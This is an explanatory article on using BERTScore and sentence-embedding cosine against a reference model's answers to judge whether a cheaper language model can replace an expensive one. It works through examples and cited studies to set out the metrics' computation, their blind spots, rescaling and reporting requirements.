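# Embedding similarity to a reference model's answers as a measure of quality

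## What is compared, and what "functionally equivalent" can mean

Embedding similarity to a reference model's answers tests whether a cheap language model (the candidate model) can do the work of an expensive one (the reference model), whose answers set the standard. A developer gives both models the same prompts, uses a neural network to turn the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers, placed so that texts used in similar ways lie near each other), and measures how close the embeddings are. Developers then report a high average similarity as "quality retained", or as evidence that the two models are "functionally equivalent". The usual scores are the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings and BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed as a general measure of generated text and tested on 363 translation and image-captioning systems.

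Suppose an online retailer uses an expensive model to answer customers' questions and has logged 2,000 questions and answers. The retailer then runs a model that costs a twentieth as much on the same questions. It must decide whether to switch, but nobody has time to read the 2,000 pairs of answers.

Firms face this decision often. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) put the cycle at roughly twelve months for products built on hosted models, because hosts withdraw old models. They also cite cost, speed and regional availability as reasons to switch. Irugalbandara and colleagues (2023) had already asked whether small open models could replace OpenAI's in production. In *Poodle*, Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl (2026) propose automating the whole process with a system that monitors a firm's calls to an expensive model, identifies a recurring task, trains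 a small model on the logged answers and offers it as a substitute. In their example, sorting product reviews into positive and negative, the system offers a model with "98% eq. results" at a twentieth of the cost.

For reviews, "equivalent" is easy to define because each answer is a label, and two labels either match or don't. The retailer's answers are paragraphs, and two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so the retailer needs a measure that allows for degrees of match, such as the similarity score.

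### The procedure

1. Collect prompts, usually from the log.
2. Take the reference model's answer to each prompt as the standard.
3. Pass both answers through an encoder, the neural network that produces embeddings. It gives either one embedding for the whole answer or one for each token (a word or piece of a word).
4. Compute a similarity score for each pair. Cosine similarity takes the angle between the two whole-text embeddings, with 1 for the same direction. BERTScore matches each token of one answer to the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities.
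5. Average the scores over all the pairs and compare the result with a threshold. If the average clears it, switch.

Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, followed all five steps for a slightly different purpose, which was to find out how far a prompt can be shortened before the answer suffers. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers. Its answers to 1,242 full prompts served as the reference, and its answers to the same prompts after fifteen different treatments served as the candidates. Chokshi made BERTScore the "headline quality metric", set a minimum of 0.90, and recommended treatments that met it. The most aggressive of these keeps little more than a prompt's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, which saves 35% of the tokens and scores 0.910.

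Others use different thresholds. Two companies that sell evaluation tools give examples: Arize suggests 0.7 as "close enough" for cosine similarity, and Evidently AI suggests 0.85 as a score below which one might mark a single answer incorrect. Chokshi calls 0.90 generally accepted. These thresholds apply to different scores and encoders, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader can't tell from the number alone how demanding a threshold is.

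The method's advantages are practical. Nobody has to write correct answers or grade outputs, because the reference model's logged answers serve as the standard. Each comparison takes only two calls to an embedding model, according to Arize, or one if the developer stores the embedding of the reference answer. The scores are also repeatable, because a fixed encoder, unlike a panel of human raters, gives the same number for the same two texts every time.

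The remaining advantage of embedding similarity is that it tolerates rewording. Older scores count shared words. BLEU, devised for machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference text. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures how many of the reference text's words or word sequences occur in the candidate. "You have 30 days to send it back" and "Returns are open for a month after purchase" share no words, so both scores are at or near zero. An encoder that has learned that "send back" and "returns" occur in similar contexts will place the two sentences fairly close together.

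In Chokshi's results, answers to prompts with only common function words removed had an average BLEU of 0.319 and an average BERTScore of 0.913 against the original answers. The gap between these numbers can't by itself show that the answers changed their wording and kept their content, because values of the two scores are spread differently over their ranges.

### Four claims under one name

Suppose the averages are high and the retailer's engineer writes "functionally equivalent" in the report. That phrase can mean at least four things: that the answers mean the same, that they are equally good, that the two models succeed at the task equally often, or that the models have the same distribution of outputs. One question from the log is enough to show how these differ. A customer bought a jacket twenty days ago and wants to return it. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, by post or over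 the counter. The reference model answered, "You have 30 days, so you can still post it back to us for a refund."

If the candidate model writes "Refunds are open for 30 days after purchase, so you still have time to mail it in", the two answers mean the same. Of the four claims this is the one that a similarity score comes closest to measuring. Some developer documentation keeps it to that use. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends the cosine of sentence embeddings for checking consistency, meaning whether a support bot gives similar answers to differently worded versions of one question. For checking whether a sentiment label is correct, the same guide compares the label with one that a person assigned. (The guide's sample code does print the cosine as a percentage, a format that makes it easy to mistake for a share of correct answers.)

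A candidate answer can mean the same thing as the reference and still be worse, or fail at its task. It could convey the same information in four paragraphs of apology, which most customers would like less. If a program reads the answer and expects the figure 30, an answer of "thirty" will break the system even though the meaning is the same.

A candidate could instead answer, "You're still in time. Bring it to any of our shops and we'll refund you." This gives the customer different instructions, so the meaning differs, but the answer is as good as the original because the customer gets the refund. Such differences are common wherever a prompt has many acceptable answers. In Chokshi's data, creative writing had an average cosine of only 0.834 under a moderate treatment, which Chokshi attributed to the model writing "a different but equally valid story". Commonsense questions, where the model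 picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, averaged 0.674, which Chokshi diagnosed as a failure. Both readings may well be right, but they rest on what Chokshi knows about stories and multiple-choice questions, and someone with only the two scores could not have told a harmless difference from a harmful one.

Two models are equally successful if their success rates match, even if they succeed on different questions. The reference model and the candidate model might each settle 1,800 of the retailer's 2,000 questions correctly, yet on up to 400 questions one could be right where the other is wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on benchmark tasks. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they differed in which items they got right. Dutta,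 Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had earlier named such changes "flips". They also found that compressed models with nearly unchanged benchmark accuracy gave significantly worse answers on MT-Bench, a test of free-form writing, so equal success on one kind of task can coexist with lower quality on another.

The last claim is the most demanding. A language model usually draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, which is why the same question can produce different answers on different days. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count two models as equal on a set of prompts only if, for every prompt *x* and every possible answer *y*, the probabilities agree:

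*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

where *P* belongs to the reference model and *Q* to the model under test. If this holds, then average quality and success rate on those prompts must be equal as well. The reverse does not follow. Gao and colleagues point out that a test which looks only at whether answers pass a checker can find no difference between two models whose distributions differ.

Two models with identical answer distributions can still give individual answers that differ in meaning. If both models recommend the post half the time and the shop half the time, a pair of answers, one drawn from each model, will disagree half the time about what the customer should do. The average similarity score would then be below its maximum even though the models don't differ.

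A cheap replacement probably won't meet this strictest reading, judging by what Gao and colleagues measured. Their test checks whether answers sampled from two different sets differ more, character by character, than answers from the same set. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected every swap among 13 models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family (it caught the swap of Llama 3.1 70B for the 8B version about three times in four). The strictest reading is better suited to checking whether a hosting company serves the model it says it does. Used for this purpose, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints as departing from the weights Meta had released. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test for the same purpose, which ranks one answer per prompt from the service against typically a hundred from a trusted copy of the model.

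An engineer who reports a high average cosine has measured roughly how similar the answers are in meaning to the reference model's, but the manager who reads the report wants to know about quality or success. Inferring quality or success from similarity requires assuming that the reference answers were good and that an answer gets worse as it differs more from them. The jacket example already contradicts the second assumption. Whether the first holds depends on where the reference answers came from, and two public-sector projects in 2025 chose different sources.

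### Reference answers and gold answers

Defra, the UK's environment department, ran a project called *Green summarisation* from 8 January to 14 February 2025 to find out whether small models could summarise documents and meeting transcripts as well as a large language model in the cloud. Defra was concerned partly about energy use and partly about privacy, since running small models locally keeps sensitive transcripts on its own machines. The team compared two small models with a large-model baseline, using ROUGE and BERTScore.

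For concise summaries, Defra found the small models' output shorter and "semantically similar to the LLM baseline", and concluded that they had captured the core meaning. For long, detailed summaries, the small models could not keep up because of limits on their output length. Defra's original question was about quality, but its positive finding is about similarity to the baseline. Treating that similarity as evidence of quality assumes that the baseline's summaries were good, for which Defra relied on its own earlier trials of large models. Those trials are reasonable grounds for optimism about the average summary, but much weaker grounds for trusting a particular one. If the large model left a decision out of its summary of a meeting, a small model's similarity score would not suffer for leaving out the same decision.

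Defra called the work a short spike with early findings and acknowledged that it had tested only two models and that its metrics "may not capture what makes a summary genuinely useful to a reader". It said that the approach needs a clear way to measure whether a summary is good enough to trust before going further, which a similarity score does not provide.

*Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, 2025), from UNESCO and University College London, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, with much smaller models trained for a single task. It also used BERTScore, but measured each model's output against human-written answers. An answer that a person has written or checked is called a gold answer. *Evaluating quality and reliability in generated outputs*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends building a set of gold answers at the start of a project,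 and warns developers who generate one with AI to take "extreme care to validate the results". Nobody has validated the answers in the retailer's log, so they are reference answers rather than gold answers, and some may be wrong.

The UNESCO and UCL figures were as follows, with energy in kilowatt-hours per thousand answers:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Small models: score | Llama 3.1 8B: energy | Small models: energy |
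|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 70.5 | 74.2 | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| Translation | 84.2 | 86.6 | 0.112 | 0.003 |
| Question answering | 90.0 | 92.7 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The small models scored higher on all three tasks, which was possible only because the standard came from outside the models being compared. If Verdadero and colleagues had used Llama's own answers as the standard, Llama would have scored a perfect 100, and a small model could at best have tied. A team that uses its expensive model as the standard therefore can't use this method to discover that the cheap one is better.

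A gold answer can be incomplete or incorrect, so Casey and colleagues also graded answers against the source documents. Similarity to a gold answer can also reflect style. The small summarisers in the UNESCO and UCL comparison are named after XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and learned from it to write like its gold answers. Some of their lead over Llama may come from a closer match to BBC house style. Verdadero and colleagues do report that the small models did worse on datasets they had not trained on.

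The report's text names BERTScore as its measure of performance, but the appendix labels the performance figures "Accuracy (%)". A BERTScore of 74.2 is an average of similarities between tokens, not the percentage of summaries that were accurate. When the findings reached the press, The Star's *Study* (2025) reported that shorter queries and more specific models could cut energy use by up to 90% "without sacrificing performance".

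## How BERTScore and sentence-embedding cosine are computed

Both scores start from one vector per token. BERTScore compares these vectors directly, while the sentence-embedding method first combines each answer's vectors into one, usually by averaging. This averaging causes most of the differences between the scores.

### How a token gets its vector

BERTScore is named after BERT, an encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, so common words stay whole and rare ones break into parts. Each token starts with the stored vector for its word piece, and BERT adds a vector for its position in the text. Each of BERT's 12 layers (24 in the larger version) then recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the tokens before and after it. The word "return" therefore starts with the same stored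 vector in "return postage" and "tax return" but has a different final vector in each.

The network learns to do this by filling gaps. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the surrounding text. Both "return" and "exchange" fit in "You can ___ the jacket within 30 days", and words that fit the same gaps tend to end up with similar vectors. That helps with rewordings, but words that would change the facts can also have similar vectors, because "14" fits the gap before "days" as well as "30" does.

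### BERTScore, step by step

Call the reference answer's token vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and the candidate answer's *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. BERTScore computes the cosine for every pair of one reference token and one candidate token, which gives a matrix with *k* rows and *m* columns. Zhang and colleagues define three scores from each token's best match in the other answer:

Recall: *R* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

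Precision: *P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

F1: *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall is the average of the best match in each row, so it falls when the candidate omits something in the reference. Precision is the average of the best match in each column, so it falls when the candidate adds something that isn't in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the most reliable of the three across their tests, and "BERTScore" on its own usually means F1.

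Suppose a customer asks the retailer who pays for posting a jacket back. The reference answer is "Shops refund postage" and the candidate answer is "Customers pay return postage", which is the opposite. Treat each word as one token and suppose the encoder gives these cosines, invented for the example:

| | Customers | pay | return | postage | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shops** | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
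| **refund** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **postage** | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Best in column** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |

*R* = (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.817

*P* = (0.70 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.800

*F* = 2 × 0.800 × 0.817 / (0.800 + 0.817) = 0.808

Every token had a reasonable match. "Shops" matched "Customers" because both are parties to a sale, and "refund" matched "return" because both belong to the same transaction. The calculation doesn't check whether the matched words together make the same claim. It also matches every token, because the formula takes the highest cosine in the row or column, however low.

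"Refund" was also the best match for both "pay" and "return". BERTScore allows this because its matching is "greedy", which means it pairs each token with its best match even if another token has the same one. MoverScore instead matches all the tokens' weight at once, minimizing the total distance, so several tokens can't all match fully with the same token. When Zhang and colleagues used that rule in BERTScore, agreement with human ratings did not consistently improve. Chen (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, found that how one cleans the text beforehand can matter more than the choice between the two rules, especially in languages whose words take many endings.

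BERTScore can also give rare words more weight, on the theory that "postage" says more about a sentence than "the" does. The weight of a token *w* is its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(*w*) = −log(share of reference answers that contain *w*)

If "Shops" occurs in half of the retailer's reference answers, "refund" in a quarter and "postage" in an eighth, their idf weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Weighted recall is then (1 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.858, up from 0.817. The weighting raises the wrong answer's score because the rarest word, "postage", is the topic both answers share, while the error is in a more common word. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting clearly helped with image captions but helped inconsistently with translations, and their software leaves it off by default.

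The formulas don't specify which encoder to use or which of its layers to take the vectors from. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer by testing each one on translations that people had rated. Middle and later-middle layers worked best, and the last few did noticeably worse. They chose layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT, 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large (a retrained BERT and their default for English), and 7 of 24 for XLNet, another large encoder. Because these choices were tuned for judging translated sentences, a different layer could work best for a support bot's paragraphs.

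BERTScore's correlation with human ratings also depends on the encoder. In *FrugalScore*, Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues (2021) computed BERTScore with six encoders. On translations, the correlation rose from 0.376 with the smallest encoder (4.4 million parameters) to 0.445 with the largest (900 million). On summaries, a BERT of 110 million parameters did as well as the largest encoder on one of the two human measures and slightly worse on the other.

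### One vector per answer

BERT can judge the similarity of two sentences by reading them together, but this is slow when there are many sentences to compare. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. They proposed encoding each sentence separately, once, and comparing the stored vectors by cosine, which cut the time to about five seconds.

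This requires pooling, which reduces many token vectors to one. Reimers and Gurevych tried three methods: averaging the token vectors (mean pooling), taking the largest value in each dimension, and using only the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text. They made the mean their default. The choice can matter a good deal. *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which compared language models' answers with gold answers by cosine, ranked twelve models using one encoder with two kinds of pooling. The rank correlation with human judgment was 0.870 with the mean and 0.756 with the marker.

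Pooled BERT vectors need further training before their cosines match human similarity ratings well. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the vectors from BERT without further training and compared the resulting cosines with people's ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs. The average correlation was 0.548, lower than the 0.613 from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Using the marker's vector instead of the average gave only 0.292. The BERT vectors did contain useful information, since a classifier trained on them did well at other tasks. But a classifier can learn which dimensions matter, while cosine treats them all alike. After further training on sentence pairs, the correlation rose to 0.749.

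Mean pooling has a simple relation to BERTScore's matrix. If *u* is the mean of the reference's token vectors and *v* the mean of the candidate's, then

cos(*u*, *v*) = [(1/*km*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ] / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

If the token vectors have length 1, as they do in BERTScore, the part in square brackets is the average of the whole matrix. BERTScore keeps only the highest value in each row and column, whereas the pooled cosine averages all the values and divides the result by the lengths of the two mean vectors.

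Averaging token vectors can completely erase the differences between two texts. For example, a reference might have two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a candidate might have two with vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each token's best match has a cosine of 0.8, so BERTScore is 0.8. The mean vectors are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), which point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and their differences rarely cancel exactly, but a cosine near 1 still shows only that the averages point in nearly the same direction.

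### What encoders learn to bring together

The further training decides what "similar" means. In one version, Reimers and Gurevych adjusted the encoder until the cosine of two sentences matched a human similarity rating. In another they used pairs of sentences labelled as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated, and trained the encoder so that a simple classifier could predict the label from the two vectors and the difference between them. A third version used triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a positive *p* that should be close to it, and a negative *n* that should be further away. Training minimises

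max(‖*a* − *p*‖ − ‖*a* − *n*‖ + ε, 0)

which reaches zero once the positive is closer than the negative by at least the margin ε.

In the triplet data, each anchor sentence was matched with a positive from the same section of a Wikipedia article and a negative from a different section. One anchor is about the broadcaster Alice Arnold joining the BBC's radio drama company in 1988, and its positive is about her gaining media attention in May 2012. Training an encoder to place these different facts close together teaches it to recognize what sentences are about, but does not reward it for learning whether they agree.

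Much larger collections of pairs have since become standard. The model card for Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a popular general-purpose encoder, lists 1.17 billion training pairs, 62% of them from Reddit comments. Others match a question with its answer, a question with a duplicate, or a scientific paper with one it cites. In training, the encoder has to pick out each text's true partner from a batch of other texts chosen at random.

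Because the alternatives are random, this task mostly tests topic. To find the answer to "How long do I have to return a jacket?" among a thousand unrelated texts, an encoder must distinguish clothes shopping from topics like chess and plumbing. It rarely has to distinguish a 30-day limit from a 14-day one, because a batch will rarely contain the same answer with one fact changed. The embeddings of both answers are therefore likely to end up near the question's embedding, and so near each other.

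Some of the training data does teach the encoder to separate sentences that contradict each other. Collections of sentence pairs that include labelled contradictions supply 277,230 of the 1.17 billion examples, or about one in 4,200. The developers sampled each collection by its own weight, so the share used in training may have been higher. Zhang and colleagues now recommend deberta-xlarge-mnli for BERTScore, and that encoder was also trained on one such collection, MNLI. Encoders can therefore learn some sensitivity to disagreement, but testing is needed to show how much.

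An emphasis on topic can also lower the score of a correct answer. In one example from Aynetdinov and Akbik, a model was asked for a Python loop. The gold answer printed a list of fruits, and the model's answer printed numbers. A human rater gave the model's answer the top grade, but its cosine was 0.49. Aynetdinov and Akbik suspect that the fruit names made the two embeddings less similar. In another example, the model was asked for a television series' genres and added a wrong one to the three in the gold answer. The rater gave this answer the second-best grade, but its cosine was 0.913. BERTScore also rated the Python answer lower, at 0.665 compared with 0.855 for the genres answer.

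### What each score preserves

Neither calculation uses word order directly. If every word had one fixed vector, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" would score a perfect 1 under both methods, since each word would have an exact match and the averages would be identical. Word order affects the scores only through its effect on the token vectors the encoder produces. To measure how much this helps BERTScore, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of questions, some paraphrases and some not, and computed how often a paraphrase pair outscored a non-paraphrase pair, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary pairs, BERTScore reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707. On pairs that differed by swapped words, BLEU fell almost to chance, at 0.527, while BERTScore fell to 0.685. Context therefore preserves some useful information about word order, though BERTScore still got nearly a third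 of the swapped-word comparisons wrong. Mean pooling depends on context in the same way, and how much word order it retains will vary with the encoder.

Extra length shows up in BERTScore as a difference between precision and recall. If the candidate adds four paragraphs of apology to a correct answer, few of the added tokens will closely match any token in the reference, so precision falls. Recall may not fall at all, because the correct answer still contains matches for the reference's tokens, and the apology only adds more possible matches. A developer who looks at both numbers can see that the candidate is padded. Pooled cosine gives only one number. The apology shifts the candidate's average embedding towards those of apologies, and the resulting drop in cosine looks the same as one caused by leaving something out. If a model merely repeats itself, the average may barely change.

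A single changed word lowers both scores less in a longer answer. If one token's best-match similarity falls from 1 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, BERTScore drops by 0.03 in a ten-token sentence and by 0.002 in a 150-token answer. The pooled cosine is even less sensitive, because changing one token shifts the mean by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, and for small shifts the cosine falls with the square of that amount. Doubling the length therefore quarters the drop in cosine but only halves the drop in BERTScore. In practice, the changed word also alters its neighbours' vectors, so real drops are larger than calculated here, but they still shrink as the answer gets longer.

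BERTScore can overrate a translation that omits a word, even in a short sentence. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references, once by human rating and once by BERTScore. One reference said that a man's car "was still running in the driveway", and the translation left out "running". The pair ranked 299th by human rating and 49th by BERTScore.

Another drawback of encoding the two answers separately is that the encoder must compress each one without using the other. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. When training covered all three topics, separate vectors did nearly as well as a BERT model that processed both arguments together. When the test topic was not in the training data, the correlation with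 human ratings was 0.507 for separate vectors and 0.572 for joint processing. BERTScore also encodes the answers separately, but it keeps every token's vector for the comparison.

### Text beyond the input limit

BERT, RoBERTa and similar encoders accept at most 512 tokens, as does the recommended deberta-xlarge-mnli, and software often discards the rest. Two of those tokens are special markers, so BERTScore's own package cuts every text after 510 tokens, a little under 400 English words. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit when comparing full peer reviews of scientific papers, so they switched to an encoder that accepts 1,024 tokens.

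The limit for all-mpnet-base-v2 is 384 tokens, and Sentence Transformers trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens. If two of the retailer's answers are identical for the first 384 tokens and then give different refund amounts, their cosine is exactly 1. The limit also depends on the software. In a discussion titled *max model size / max seq length*, a user called paulmoonraker loaded the encoder through a more general library, truncated the same text at 384 tokens and at a longer length, and got two different vectors. A maintainer explained that the encoder can run on up to 512 tokens but that 384 is the recommended length. Two teams could therefore use the same encoder on the same long answers and report different scores.

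Embedding models from 2025 onwards largely remove this problem. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models (2025), for example, are built from a large language model and accept about 32,000 tokens, far more than almost any support answer contains. They use the last token's vector instead of a mean, and a developer can put an instruction before the text to state what the embedding is for. Training still pulls matched pairs together, but it contrasts them with near misses as well as random texts, which should teach finer distinctions. The score is still one cosine between two vectors, and a longer limit means each vector has to summarise more text.

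Many evaluations still use the older tools. In August 2026, Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* page still listed all-mpnet-base-v2 as the highest-quality of its original general-purpose models. The latest release of BERTScore's package is *bert-score 0.3.13* by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (February 2023). *How Does India Cook Biryani?* (2026) describes BERTScore with the same greedy matching and optional weighting as the original paper.

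### What a report must state

A BERTScore is impossible to reproduce and hard to interpret without its settings. On one set of example files, Zhang and colleagues show an F1 of 0.959 without optional rescaling and 0.759 with it. Their package prints a code with each result that records the encoder, layer, weighting, software versions and any rescaling, and they ask users to publish it.

Software versions matter because updates have changed scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that a faster tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, gives different results from the standard one. According to release notes on PyUp, a change in an underlying library lowered BERTScore's correlation with human ratings, and reproducing the original paper's RoBERTa results requires version 0.2.2 of the BERTScore package. SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, comes with a warning that its default results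 may not match those of the original implementation. A Hugging Face wrapper selects an encoder based on the language code if the user doesn't name one, so a developer may not know which encoder produced the score.

For sentence embeddings, Aynetdinov and Akbik ask anyone who departs from their choice of encoder to name the one they used. Given the differences in pooling and input limits, the name alone isn't sufficient. A reproducible report needs the following:

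| | BERTScore | Sentence-embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Exact name and layer | Exact name and version |
| Calculation | Precision, recall or F1; idf on or off; raw or rescaled | Pooling method; any instruction placed before the text |
| Input | Token limit; share of answers that exceed it | Token limit; share of answers that exceed it |
| Preparation | Any cleaning of the text, including extra spaces | Any cleaning of the text |
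| Software | Package, library and tokenizer versions | Library version, or provider and date for a hosted model |

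## What a given score means: floor, ceiling and threshold

Even if a report states all those settings, a BERTScore of 0.93 does not mean that the candidate model has kept 93% of the reference model's quality, because with most encoders even unrelated answers score far above 0. With BERTScore's default English encoder, random pairs of sentences from the web score about 0.83 on average, so 0.93 is a little over halfway from there to a perfect match.

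### Why unrelated texts score high

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts would be close to 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) tested whether three models do this by averaging the cosine between randomly chosen words. The average was above 0 in every layer that used context. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy.

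Suppose every vector has length 1 and a component of 0.9 along the same direction. Even if the vectors are otherwise unrelated, the cosine of any two will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so two texts with nothing in common can still get a high score. In Ethayarajh's example, if two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a pair at 0.95 is less similar than the average random pair. Ethayarajh corrected for this by measuring the average cosine between random words for each layer and subtracting it.

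Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine between two embeddings can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. They studied a simple linear recommendation method that gives each user and item a vector and predicts the user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). Under one common way of training, the developer can multiply one dimension of all the user vectors by 10 and divide the same dimension of all the item vectors by 10 without changing any prediction, but the cosines between items change. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but dividing the second dimension by 10 moves them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The data can't determine which cosine is right.

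Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but their derivation covers only linear models. They suggested training the model on cosine similarity as a remedy. Many sentence encoders are already trained this way, so the result is a weaker objection to them than the paper's title might suggest.

Newer work finds the worst crowding mostly in language models that were not trained to compare texts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders on seven sets of sentence pairs. In nine, a few dimensions held a disproportionate share of the variance. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one of 768 dimensions and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. The rank correlation between cosine and the human labels averaged 0.324 for the nine crowded encoders and 0.602 for the other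 ten. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from the crowded encoders, their correlation rose to 0.417.

Most encoders with training on text pairs were in the well-spread group, and there no other simple measure beat cosine by a useful margin. RoBERTa without such training was in the crowded group. (Parupudi used a smaller RoBERTa than BERTScore's default.)

An encoder that is well-spread on Parupudi's test can still give high scores to unrelated texts, because the test measures how the vectors vary around their average, not how far that average is from zero. BGE-base was among the well-spread encoders, but Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that it gave 41.8% of a set of sentence pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, when people had rated only 24.5% of them that similar. Its scores were too high, but they ranked the pairs in much the same order as the human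 ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.859.

### Rescaling BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues noticed that BERTScore's values fall in a narrow range and added an optional correction:

rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The baseline *b* is the average BERTScore of unrelated sentences. The estimate comes from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and encoder, drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A rescaled score of 0 therefore means that two sentences are as similar as random pairs from the web are on average, and 1 still means a perfect match.

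The baseline for RoBERTa-large follows from the raw and rescaled F1 that Zhang and colleagues give for their example files:

*b* = (0.959333 − 0.759045) / (1 − 0.759045) = 0.831

A developer who gets a raw score of 0.936 and is tempted to report "93.6% of the quality" would then have

(0.936 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) = 0.62

The exact baseline can vary. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* reports that rescaling lowered the average score on a set of German-to-English translations from 0.9311 to 0.5758. Those figures imply a baseline of about 0.838, which would turn 0.936 into 0.60. The BERTScore package includes baseline files with separate values for each layer and for precision, recall and F1, and a developer should use those instead of 0.83.

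If Chokshi's scores came from the default encoder, the same conversion lowers the required minimum from 0.90 to 0.41, and the score of the most aggressive recommended treatment from 0.910 to 0.47. The converted scores aren't necessarily bad, but they are less reassuring than the originals.

Rescaling is linear, so it adds no information and doesn't change the ranking of models or the correlation with human ratings. It multiplies every difference between scores, and any noise in the average, by the same factor. With a baseline of 0.831 that factor is about 6, so a raw gap of 0.01 between two candidate models becomes 0.06.

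### Four models above 99%

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026) shows how misleading a narrow range of scores can be. Four open models answered 11,515 questions posted on Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025, using fewer than 50 words per answer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models tested, wrote the reference for each question by summarizing the Reddit replies. One of the researchers checked a tenth of the references.

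| Model | Cosine (%) | BERTScore F1 (%) | BLEU-1 (%) | F1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.51 | 84.83 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47 | 84.03 | 7.58 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.10 | 83.33 | 3.71 | 0.01 |
| Gemma2-9B | 99.20 | 83.29 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

BLEU-1 counts shared single words. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the baseline of 0.831 to the paper's F1 scores, assuming these are raw scores from the default layer.

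Krishnappa and colleagues computed cosine by averaging the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, which was not trained to compare texts. Such an encoder could easily give 99% to almost any two pieces of English prose. They call the gap between the cosine and BLEU columns a "semantic-lexical paradox" and conclude that the models preserve meaning while changing nearly all the words, but the choice of encoder is a simpler explanation.

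The paper's own examples support this. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, the reference model listed the building of the pyramids, several disappearances and a lost TV remote. Gemma answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which was not in the reference. The cosine was 99.52%, above Gemma's average, but the BERTScore F1 was 82.30%, which is below the baseline and would rescale to −0.05. For another question, GPT-OSS-20B answered with a bare list of office words such as "hello" and "deadline", and still got a cosine of 97.95%. Across all 11,515 questions, the lowest cosine for any answer from Gemma, Llama or Mistral was 97.8%.

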